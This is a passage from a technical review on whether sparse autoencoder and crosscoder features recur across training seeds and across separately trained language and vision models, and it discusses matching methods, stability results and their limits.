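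The features in the two dictionaries have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times and both cosines were at least 0.7.

By this rule, the dictionaries shared 42 percent of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for a layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent. The threshold matters less for these features than it did for GPT-2's neurons, because the cosines form two groups, one high and one low. Allowing several features to share a partner hardly changes the result.

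Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on the Pythia layer. About 35 percent of features had no match in any of the eight runs. If every feature had the same 42 percent chance of a match in each new run, only about 1 percent would have had none (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013), so features differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share of unmatched features fell as runs were added, but the curve that best fits this decline levels off above zero. The most frequently active features tended to match in all eight runs and the rarest in none, but matches did not rise steadily with frequency, and many unmatched features were active fairly often.

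An unmatched feature can still have a clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write an explanation of each feature and then use it to predict where the feature would be active. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the predictions based on its explanation were right about 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who had trained only the second autoencoder would probably not have found the first feature.

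The recurrence rate also depends on the autoencoder's design and training. On Pythia, it fell when the dictionary was larger or when more features could be active at once, and it rose with longer training. Features recurred more often in autoencoders that use ReLU and penalise large activations, like those of Bricken and colleagues, than in TopK autoencoders. Earlier studies of this older type had found more than 90 percent of features shared on GPT-2, though with smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to a training objective with many local optima, and suspect that the abrupt cut-off in TopK makes it worse. With k = 64, TopK keeps the 64 largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change can replace one feature with another.

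One study found good matches between dictionary features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2, using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every autoencoder in the collection started from the same random seed, so the good matches probably depend partly on the shared seed.

### Larger dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, measured how often features recur at three dictionary sizes. They trained TopK autoencoders on Gemini Embedding 2's representations of about 90 million texts. This Google model turns a whole text into one list of 3,072 numbers. At each size they retrained with another seed and counted one-to-one matches between the two runs' features with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7.

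| Dictionary size | Active features per text (k) | Features matched across seeds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

As the dictionary grows, the share of matching features falls but their number rises. Growing the dictionary from 512 to 4,096 features added 3,584 features and 3,094 matches. Growing it to 32,768 added 28,672 features and 14,292 matches, so about half of the extra capacity went to features that the other seed also found. The recurring part can therefore keep growing, although Paulo and Belrose conclude from the falling share that autoencoders seem to diverge with scale. Some of the fall may come from k, which doubled at the largest size.

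Peng and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory in which a model's representations are sums of "atomic" features, only a few of which are present in any input. They prove that if the atoms occur in enough combinations, any other dictionary that describes the representations exactly is less economical. A dictionary too small for all the atoms should recover the most common ones. Specifically, any autoencoder whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers every atom whose frequency exceeds some multiple of the combined frequency of the atoms that don't fit. Dictionaries trained from two seeds would then share the common atoms but could differ on the rare ones.

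The theorem guarantees far less than the experiment found. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom falls as 1/i², the atoms beyond the 32,768th have a combined frequency of about 1/32,768 on the same scale, which is roughly the frequency of the 181st atom. Even if the unknown multiple were 1, the theorem would guarantee recovery of only about 181 atoms, whereas the two seeds agreed on 17,856 features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is weak and report simulations in which autoencoders recover many more atoms than it guarantees.

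Their other results fit the theory better. Of the 4,096 features in the middle dictionary, 72.6 percent had a match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 features. The figure for the retrained version was 72.7 percent. Features that were active more often were also more likely to persist. But when Peng and colleagues kept the size at 4,096 and raised k from 32 to 128, 72.0 percent of features matched, compared with 87.0 percent when they changed the seed. Researchers choose k, and here it affected the dictionary more than the seed did.

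### Almost always or almost never

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, enough to estimate how often each feature recurs. They trained them on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, where each token has 768 activations. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features and k = 64, and all of them saw the same data in the same order.

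One autoencoder served as an anchor. Each of its features was scored by the fraction of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. This fraction estimates the probability that the feature would reappear in a new run. Several anchor features may have the same partner under this rule, but one-to-one matching selects almost exactly the same set of features.

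On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs, so a comparison with one other run would match about 75 percent of features on average. The rates cluster near 0 and 1. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other runs (91 of 95) and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent (4 of 95). One of their tables for this setting lists 52 percent of features as stable and 10 percent as unstable, while another lists 45 and 8 percent. The remaining 38 or 47 percent must reappear in a little over 60 percent of the other runs on average to give the overall average of 75 percent. Because so many features fall between the two groups, the dictionary's features do not divide cleanly into a shared set and a private one.

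Stable and unstable features respond to different kinds of text. Typical explanations of unstable features mention "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" or words that begin with "Div". Some stable features respond to the phrase "so as to" and its relatives, reflexive pronouns, or negated continuations such as "no longer". The word "substring" appears in 39 percent of explanations for unstable features and 11 percent for stable ones, whereas "phrase" appears in 4 percent for unstable features and 32 percent for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 labelled explanations from both groups without telling it what the labels meant, and it correctly classified 88 of 100 new explanations.

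Recurrence falls less consistently with dictionary size in experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 features on three models. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell from 22 to 9 percent in layer 4 as the dictionary grew, but rose from 3 to 4 percent in layer 10. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6 to 47 percent. Dictionary size alone therefore does not predict how reproducible a dictionary is.

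### What the unstable features contribute

Unstable features might be accidents that the autoencoder could do without. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues masked some features, setting their activations to zero, and rebuilt the residual stream from the rest. They masked four times as many unstable features as stable ones to allow for frequency, because unstable features are active on about 0.18 percent of tokens and stable ones on 0.44 percent. They chose the features at random and repeated each test ten times.

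They measured explained variance, the fraction of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. They also measured GPT-2's error in predicting the next token when the masked reconstruction replaced its real activations at layer 7. Masking the unstable features barely changed the explained variance and increased the prediction error only modestly. Masking far fewer stable features did much more harm on both measures.

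This result follows partly from the method. An autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations using a few features at a time, so every run is pushed to learn the directions that matter most for reconstruction. The rest of the dictionary is the autoencoder's own surplus capacity, which different seeds can fill differently with little loss in reconstruction quality. The objection to the Platonic argument therefore applies to the autoencoder as well as to the model.

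The averages can also hide an effect on particular words. A feature that responds to "Tor" could be important whenever a word begins that way and still barely change the mean error over all text. The unstable features also seem to help the autoencoder with reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from features that recurred often and trained it a little longer, some features drifted towards directions with lower reappearance rates.

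### The same region of the space, different directions

The plain and rotated networks stored size and brightness in the same plane but along different axes, and something similar may happen to unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a run's unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than an equal number of stable ones. The unstable features span about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions and the stable ones about 620, counting only directions that carry a substantial part of the variation.

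The region that unstable features occupy recurs from run to run. The researchers found the r dimensions that best fit the unstable features of one run. For a given r, these dimensions fit the unstable features of another run nearly as well. The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, reached 0.73, whereas calling every feature unstable would score below 0.2. It did almost as well on a run not used in its training.

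However, the region has 450 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size in a 768-dimensional space would contain, on average, 59 percent of the squared length of any direction. The region's recurrence shows that unstable features are not scattered evenly over the space, but it falls well short of showing that each run has the same underlying features in a different form.

To test whether ambiguity within a region can cause instability by itself, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. The autoencoders recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

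The plane is a difficult case because it holds many more features than dimensions. Suppose one true feature points along (1, 0), another along (0, 1), and a third halfway between them, along (0.71, 0.71). A data point with the first two features lies at (1, 1), which is also 1.41 times the third. An autoencoder that may use only a few features per data point can describe this one with the third feature instead of the first two, and different seeds may learn different substitutions of this kind.

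The toy model involves more than simple rotation. As with the rotated axes, four directions at right angles are enough to match every direction in the plane at a threshold of 0.7, so if every run had spread its features over the plane, nearly all of them would have had matches in other runs. Only a quarter reappeared, so the learned features must have left parts of the plane uncovered or pointed partly out of it. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the learned subspaces were clearly more alike across seeds than random ones, a weaker result than recovering the plane exactly. They present the mechanism as one that can produce instability, without claiming that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

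### More stable dictionaries

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent. Changing the type of autoencoder makes a larger difference than adding data. The following figures are for GPT-2 dictionaries with 16,384 features, roughly 60 of them active at a time.

| Type of autoencoder | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
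|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| ReLU with a penalty on activations | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |

JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of k. In the table, the types with more stable features are less accurate, and the oldest type is the most stable and least accurate. The trade-off is not strict, since JumpReLU and TopK both reached an explained variance of 0.902, but 3.8 percent of JumpReLU's features were unstable, compared with 11.8 percent of TopK's. JumpReLU used 93 active features and TopK used 80.

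Gerasimov and colleagues also built a stable dictionary directly. They pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and trained the result briefly on about 2 million more tokens. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary. On a standard set of evaluations it did slightly better on two measures, one of them how well explanations of its features predict activations, and slightly worse on two others. The method requires training several autoencoders, and it makes a dictionary more reproducible by leaving out features that did not recur, without showing what those features were.

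Weight penalties, which are related to the weight decay that can remove idle units from a network, are a less compute-intensive remedy. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small penalty on squared weights to TopK autoencoders trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M. They compared three seeds under the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose, which requires both encoder and decoder to match. Among the features still alive after training, the shared fraction rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent.

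At k = 40, however, the penalty reduced the dictionary from 16,384 usable features to 1,699. The number of shared features therefore grew from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than the percentages suggest. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by choosing a smaller dictionary, but they did not check this by training an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 features.

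They also tested whether the surviving features were better for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model writes. An attempt counted as a success if a judge, GPT-5.1, found the text more closely related to the feature's explanation. The success rate rose from 6.3 to 13.0 percent with the penalised dictionary. But the comparison excluded 115 of the 300 features sampled from that dictionary because they had no valid explanation. If all attempts with those had failed, the rate would have been 8 percent.

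Their baseline of under 2 percent is far below the 42 percent that Paulo and Belrose found, although both studies used TopK dictionaries on a Pythia model and the same matching rule. The studies used different Pythia models, layers and dictionaries. The matching rule alone can also greatly change the rate. In a preliminary experiment on images of handwritten digits, Jedryszek and Crook found that 48 percent of features had a partner when matched by decoder direction alone, but only 1.7 percent did under the strict rule. Gerasimov and colleagues matched features by decoder direction only, as did Peng and colleagues in their seed comparisons, so their rates are likely to be higher than the strict rule would give.

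### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features with the same direction can be active on different inputs, and removing them would then change the model in different ways. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether the effect of removing a feature carries over from one dictionary to another in two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which produce a list of activations for each patch of an image. Li trained five autoencoders with different seeds in each of three settings and sampled 128 features from each dictionary. Pairing every sampled feature with its one-to-one match in each of the other four dictionaries gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

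For each matched pair, Li subtracted one feature's contribution from a layer's activations, ran the later layers, and recorded how the encoder's output changed. He did the same separately with the other feature. The error is the squared distance between the two changes, summed over the test images, divided by the squared size of the first change. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means the two changes differ by at most half the size of the first.

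| Setting | Dictionary size | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs with matching effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 (70%) |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features, or when the second autoencoder kept random decoder directions. Matching by direction therefore identifies features that act alike, but it also pairs many that do not. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed. The pass rate was higher for the dictionary of 3,072 features than for one twice its size on the same layer (41 percent), which agrees with the finding that smaller dictionaries are more reproducible.

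The threshold of 0.7 is too loose for this purpose, as a formula of Li shows. If we compare only what the two features add at the layer itself, before any later layer acts, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations over all image patches, and r is the size of the second feature's activations relative to the first. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, and is then 1 − (cρ)². To get it down to 0.25, cρ must be at least 0.87. So even if two features are active on exactly the same patches, a decoder cosine of 0.7 leaves an error of at least 0.51. A simple rule that predicts a pass whenever the error at the layer is at most 0.25 was wrong on only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, so most of the disagreement is already present there.

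Li also tried to replace a feature with several from the other dictionary, using either up to eight features chosen one at a time or a weighted sum of all of them. Some such combination should work if unstable features are only different axes for the same region, but neither method helped much. In any setting, the weighted sum passed for at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 pairs without two cosines above 0.7.

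This is evidence against the most optimistic reading of the shared subspaces. Two dictionaries can span the same directions but activate their features on different inputs, in which case no fixed weighted sum of one dictionary's contributions will reproduce a feature of the other. However, the evidence comes from different models, and from autoencoders trained on only 4,000 images, or about a million patches at most. Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion tokens and found that instability declines with more data. Nobody has yet run the ablation test on the GPT-2 dictionaries whose subspaces recur.

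### From the dictionary to the model

If 58 percent of a dictionary's features fail to reappear, then training the autoencoder does not single out one description of the model's activations. It does not follow that 58 percent of the model's features are idiosyncratic, because the comparison involves only one model. Paulo and Belrose therefore treat a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations, not as a list of the features the model uses.

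Peng and colleagues think that such a list may exist and that current dictionaries recover only part of it. The two positions imply different results for much larger dictionaries with a well-chosen k. If the atomic theory is right, the features shared between seeds should grow in number until they cover nearly all the atoms. If there is no unique list, a substantial part of the dictionary should keep varying between seeds. Peng and colleagues compare seeds only up to 32,768 features, which is too few to settle the question. The 8 percent plateau in GPT-2 does not settle it either, since a dictionary of 16,384 features may be too small to include the rarer atoms.

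Some of the recurring features must reflect structure that the model learned in training, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features were stable. The features still received explanations that scored well, so a plausible explanation alone is not evidence of learned structure.

A feature can still recur in every dictionary when the model doesn't use it. In the network that told animals from vehicles, the "black" unit had no effect on the output but accounted for most of the activation. Any autoencoder trained on that layer would need a feature for it, so the feature would recur under every seed. A small feature that the model relied on could be absent from every dictionary, because leaving it out would hardly worsen the reconstruction. The dictionaries share the features that the reconstruction task fixes, which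 may differ from those that the model's own tasks fix.

The recurrence rate on a single model is a ceiling for the match rate between models. Suppose that 42 percent of features match when researchers retrain the dictionary on one model, and 30 percent match when they train dictionaries on two different models. Then 70 percent go unmatched between the models, but 58 percent would go unmatched even if the models were identical.

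## Dictionary features shared by separately trained models

Decoder directions from two separately trained models can't be meaningfully compared by cosine, because the models don't share a common space. If we rotated a model's residual stream and adjusted the surrounding weights to match, every decoder direction would change but the model would behave essentially as before, so a low cosine between features of two models is not evidence that the features differ. If the models differ in width, the cosine is undefined.

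To compare features across separately trained models, researchers correlate the features' activations on the same text, learn a rotation that aligns one model's representations with the other's, or train a single dictionary on both models.

### Correlating activations

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers from different seeds, fitted a dictionary to each, and compared features by correlating their activations on the same text. The two models' features resembled each other more than they resembled the neurons of their own model. We would expect this if training runs learn similar features and mix them differently across neurons. However, one-layer transformers are much simpler than the models people use.

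Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, extended the comparison to larger models, such as Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They paired each feature with its most correlated counterpart, then tested whether the paired features were arranged alike, using two scores that are unaffected by rotation. The first measures how strongly weighted sums of coordinates correlate between the two sets of decoder directions. For a pair of middle layers in the two Gemma models, it was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings. The second compares the distances between features and was only 0.195, against almost zero for random pairings. So the two sets of directions correspond fairly well up to a linear map, but much less well in their exact geometry.

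These scores typically cover only about 20 percent of feature pairs. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their top tokens, and pairs in which several features shared a partner. The dropped features aren't necessarily idiosyncratic, since both models may well have features for punctuation. The sample was also small, at 30,000 tokens for Pythia dictionaries of 32,768 features. A feature active on one token in 100,000 would probably never appear in it, and two features that were each active once, on the same token, would correlate perfectly by accident. Lan and colleagues leave open whether the unmatched features are missing from one of the models or only from its dictionary.

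### Rotating one model onto another

A stricter test is to apply a dictionary trained on one model to another. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained sparse autoencoders at seven points in the residual stream of one of nine public Pythia-70M models, which differ in their seeds, and applied them unchanged to the others. The average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75. It was always negative from the third of the six layers onward, so the dictionary did worse there than a constant guess of the average activation.

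McCann then found the rotation that brought the second model's activations as close as possible to the first model's on the same text. The same autoencoders scored between 0.85 and 0.99 on the rotated activations. The rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix (no rotation) was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is √(2 × 512) = 32. McCann concludes that dictionaries are universal up to a rotation.

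A good reconstruction score after rotation shows that two models' main directions of variation correspond on the same text, but not that their individual features do. McCann ran the same test on a tiny transformer trained to match brackets. The autoencoders scored about 0.98 to 0.99 on the rotated activations of a sibling model, but they also scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same average and covariance as the real activations.

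McCann also correlated each Pythia feature's activations on the first model with its activations on the second, using the same autoencoder for both. Without the rotation, the average correlation was close to zero. With it, the average was between 0.25 and 0.44 depending on the layer, and between 15 and 51 percent of features had a correlation above 0.5. Using a single autoencoder is useful because differences between dictionary seeds cannot cause the mismatch. But a rotation preserves the angles between features, and as Liu, Issa and colleagues showed for superposition, two models can store the same features with different angles between them. No rotation can then align all the features.

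Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia model, at least 99 percent of features in the intermediate layers had a partner in the other model with a decoder cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was above 0.9, without any rotation. If the two models' coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match for a feature among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.16. McCann treats the high cosines as a misleading measure but does not explain how they arise. The autoencoders may all have started from the same random weights and changed little during training, since McCann trained and evaluated them on only about 65,000 tokens, whereas Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion. In that case, the shared starting weights would explain the agreement between the dictionaries, rather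 than anything in the models.

McCann notes that nobody has tried the method on models with more than 10 billion parameters. In an online summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to particularly scrutinize the claim that the rotations are random. A fitted rotation is nearly arbitrary along directions in which the activations barely vary, so it would look random whatever the models had in common.

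### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether. It learns one list of features for both models, with a single activation per feature and a separate direction in each model:

x_A ≈ f₁d₁ᴬ + f₂d₂ᴬ + …

x_B ≈ f₁d₁ᴮ + f₂d₂ᴮ + …

Here x_A and x_B are the two models' activations on the same text. Both models use a feature if both of its directions are long, but if dᴮ is close to zero, the feature contributes only to model A. A common measure is the length of dᴬ divided by the sum of the two lengths, which is 0.5 for an evenly shared feature and 1 for one exclusive to A.

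The resulting count of exclusive features depends heavily on how the crosscoder is set up. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which the original version can make shared features look exclusive. It penalises each feature by its activation times the sum of the lengths of its directions in the two models. Suppose a feature contributes 3 units to model A's activations and 0.2 to model B's, and the penalty is 1 per unit. The lowest total of squared error and penalty comes from contributions of 2.5 and 0, so the feature looks exclusive to A although B has it too. The penalty is also the same for one shared feature with two directions of length 1 as for two exclusive features with one such direction each, so a crosscoder can record a shared feature as one exclusive feature for each model.

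Minder and colleagues compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat-tuned version. The original method labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed a check because they also helped to explain the base model's activations. When the researchers replaced the sparsity penalty with a fixed budget of active features, most of the features labelled exclusive passed. A fixed budget discourages splitting one feature into two, because the pair takes up two places instead of one. The chat model started from the base model's weights, so this comparison doesn't estimate how much separately trained models differ, but the same artefacts could arise with any pair.

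Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied the method to models with different architectures and found a bias in the other direction. A shared feature reduces the error for both models, so training favors shared features and the crosscoder learns exclusive ones late. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative length of 0.89, where 1 would mean a feature exclusive to Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for each model and stopped those features from contributing to the other model, testing exclusive shares of 1, 3 and 5 percent. Because this share is set in advance, it does not measure how many exclusive features the models have.

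Jiralerspong and Bricken tested individual features by translating each feature's direction into the other model with a separately trained linear map, adding it to both models' activations while they generated text, and having a language model judge whether the effects were alike. Reserved features tested as exclusive to one model more often than the most lopsided features of an ordinary crosscoder. They included a feature for Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. But Jiralerspong and Bricken write that most of the supposedly exclusive features do not capture meaningful differences in behaviour. In simulations with known features, reserving space recovered more of the truly exclusive ones but usually also produced more false positives.

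The features found also depended on the crosscoder's random seed. In three runs with 5 percent reserved, the broad feature for party narratives appeared every time, but the one for American exceptionalism appeared only twice. The political features also have an obvious source in the data and instructions that each company used. They show that differently trained models differ, which Huh and colleagues never denied, but they are poor evidence that models fill spare capacity with idiosyncratic content.

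*ChronoLens* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods. To guard against false positives, it accepts a result only if the crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as a null version. For a comparison of two models, a natural null would be a crosscoder trained on a model and a rotated copy of itself, because any exclusive feature it found would have to be an artefact.

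### Four models and one dictionary

Joint dictionaries can also cover more than two models. Thasarathan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on three vision models. At each step, a randomly chosen model supplied the activations, and the dictionary had to reconstruct the activations of all three. The researchers then compared its features by cosine similarity with those of an ordinary dictionary trained on each model. For one model, 38 percent of the joint dictionary's features had a partner with a cosine above 0.5, and for the others 26 and 23 percent did. A new seed alone would produce some of this mismatch, and some may come from the pressure to find features that suit all three models.

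Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, come closest to separating these effects. They trained a joint dictionary of 32,768 features on Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, four language models of about a billion parameters from different developers. Because the models split text into different tokens, the researchers compared activations at points where all four had processed exactly the same words. During training, they selected the active features sometimes using all four models together and sometimes using one model alone, so that the dictionary could later be used with any single model.

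When the 128 active features were selected separately for each model, an average of 59 were the same in all four. Random selection from the 32,768 features would produce almost no overlap. The researchers also left out each model in turn, trained the dictionary on the other three, and then fitted only an encoder and decoder for the fourth. When the other three models' activations determined which features were active, the fourth model's reconstruction captured 94 to 96 percent as much variance as one from its own dictionary. The features that explain most of the variance in one of these models therefore have counterparts in the others.

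However, the models' own dictionaries left about 17 percent of the variance unexplained on average, and this unexplained part could include rare or weak private features.

How much the same four models appear to share depends on the joint dictionary used to compare them. In the dictionary of Ognev and colleagues, most features serve all four models about equally. In the dictionaries they trained on the same text with earlier methods, a typical feature belonged almost entirely to one model in at least one pair. Both comparisons used the same models, so the difference came from how the dictionaries were trained.

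### What is left for the model

A feature can look exclusive to one model because the other model lacks it, because the other model's dictionary missed it, or because the two models' versions of it fall just short of the matching threshold. The correlations that Ognev and colleagues report help distinguish these cases.

| Comparison | Typical correlation between matched features |
|---|---|
| Two dictionaries with different seeds, same model | 0.77 |
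| Separate dictionaries, different models | 0.44 |
| One joint dictionary, different models | 0.785 |

The first figure comes from a single pair of runs. If it is typical, reseeding the dictionary explains some of the mismatch between models but not the drop from 0.77 to 0.44. The joint dictionary removes that drop, which suggests that much of it occurs because separate dictionaries divide similar content differently. But the joint dictionary was trained to favor agreement between models, so its figure is probably too high.

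The choice of threshold strongly affects how many features count as exclusive here. The median correlation between separate dictionaries is 0.44, so more than half of the features would count as exclusive at a threshold of 0.5, and fewer than half at 0.4.

With match rates in place of correlations, we could correct for the dictionary's seed. Suppose a feature that both models have turns up in the second model's dictionary as often as it would in a new dictionary for the first model. Then

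share of features in both models = match rate between models / match rate within one model.

With the rates from the earlier example, 30 and 42 percent, 71 percent of features would be shared and 29 percent would be private to a model. The correction assumes that both rates use the same matching rule, that no match is accidental, and that private features are no harder for a dictionary to find than shared ones. The last assumption is doubtful because rare features recur least often, even within one model.

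No study appears to have measured both rates on models that differ only in their seeds, so the share of features idiosyncratic to a model is still unknown. In McCann's test, between 49 and 85 percent of features failed to carry over at a threshold of 0.5. This probably overstates the idiosyncratic share, because the dictionary came from one model and the map between models was a rigid rotation. In the joint dictionary of Ognev and colleagues, 27,514 of the 32,768 features were active in at least two of the four models, so at most 16 percent were specific to one model. This probably understates the idiosyncratic share, because training encouraged features to be shared.

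The missing experiment is feasible because the Pythia models trained from different seeds are public and small. A researcher could train several well-fitted dictionaries on each model, apply one matching rule within and between models, and use a crosscoder on a model and its rotated copy to count false positives.

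## Whether the unshared part does anything

Even if many of a network's features are its own, the Platonic argument loses little if those features do nothing. Two earlier results point that way. Removing non-universal neurons from GPT-2 small made little difference to its predictions, and masking unstable dictionary features raised the model's error only modestly. But both tests measured the average error on ordinary text, and a small change in that average fits three quite different situations:

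- The feature has no effect on any input, like the "black" unit whose outgoing weight is zero.
- The feature has a small effect on the training task, like the one for "Tor", which can matter only when a word begins that way.
- The feature matters only on unfamiliar inputs. The two XOR networks agree on all four inputs of their task, but disagree when both inputs are 0.5.

Removing features and measuring the average error can rule out a large effect on familiar inputs, but it can't tell these three apart.

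### Dimensions that few vision models share

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models with different designs, training objectives and training data. They gave each model 22,248 photographs of objects, 12 from each of 1,854 categories, and recorded the activations in its penultimate layer. They then computed the similarity of every pair of photographs as exp(−distance²/2σ²), which is 1 if the model represents the two identically and falls towards 0 as the representations move apart. Finally, they approximated the resulting table S by a product,

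S ≈ WWᵀ,

where W has one row for each photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, which lists how strongly each photograph belongs to it. For example, one dimension has its highest values for plates of food, and another for round objects such as dials and wheels.

These lists cover the same photographs in every model, so they can be compared directly. Mahner and colleagues paired each of a model's 50 dimensions with one from another model and took the squared cosine between the two. Lists without negative numbers overlap a little even when they are unrelated, so the researchers also shuffled the photographs 1,000 times and found the level that the shuffled scores exceeded only 5% of the time. If the squared cosine is 0.5 and this chance level is 0.2, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.375. A dimension's universality is its average corrected score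 over the other 161 models.

The scores of the 8,100 dimensions run from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the decomposition on a single model gives a median score of 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions recur imperfectly. The food dimension scored 0.30 and the round-object dimension 0.15. A third dimension, which scored 0.01, had its highest values for a mix of animals, food, tools and people, and all ten people who rated it saw nothing in common among the pictures. Overall, raters found no common property in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions but in only 4 percent of the most universal ones, most of which group photographs by a concept.

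Leaving a model-specific dimension out of the reconstruction of S reduces accuracy about as much as leaving out a universal one, so the model-specific dimensions are a substantial part of the representation and may not be noise. Models with higher average universality were also no better at classifying photographs. Across the 101 models with a reported accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, the rank correlation between average universality and accuracy was −0.04.

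Mahner and colleagues then used the dimensions to predict monkeys' brain activity and people's judgements. The brain activity was recorded in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, of two macaques that had viewed the same photographs. The judgements were people's choices of the odd one out among three photographs. Models with higher average universality predicted both better, with a correlation of 0.74 for the monkeys and 0.76 for the people.

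The researchers also split each model's 50 dimensions at the median into a universal half and a model-specific half. The universal half predicted the IT recordings significantly better. It also predicted 42 percent of the human choices, compared with 37 percent for the model-specific half and 33 percent for guessing. So the model-specific half contains less of what people base their choices on, but it still beats guessing by about two fifths as much as the universal half does.

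The link with human choices may come partly from the photographs and the network designs, as well as from training. Among networks with random weights, those whose dimensions recurred more often in other random networks predicted human choices better (r = 0.67) but did not predict IT activity better (r = 0.06). Adjusting for how closely each model's dimensions follow object categories lowers the correlation with human choices from 0.76 to 0.58 but barely changes the correlation with IT activity.

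This is good evidence that what models share is closer to biological vision than what they don't, but weak evidence that the unshared part does nothing, because a dimension that predicts a monkey's brain activity poorly could still affect the model's answers. A dimension in this study is a list of values for photographs, not a direction in the layer, so we can't simply delete it from the network and see which answers change.

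The label "model-specific" also covers more than idiosyncratic features. A dimension that few other models share may still recur whenever someone retrains the same design on the same data. Mahner and colleagues add that their method can't recover features in superposition, so some of the uninterpretable dimensions may be mixtures of features that other models also have.

### Different outputs from different seeds

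A more direct test is to compare what separately trained models produce. In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, along with variants that differ only in the seed for the starting weights, the order of the training data or the subset of data. The variants gave different probabilities to the possible next tokens, but they became more alike over training. The abstract of this conference talk doesn't give the size of these differences. The variants trained on different subsets may also differ because they were trained on different text.

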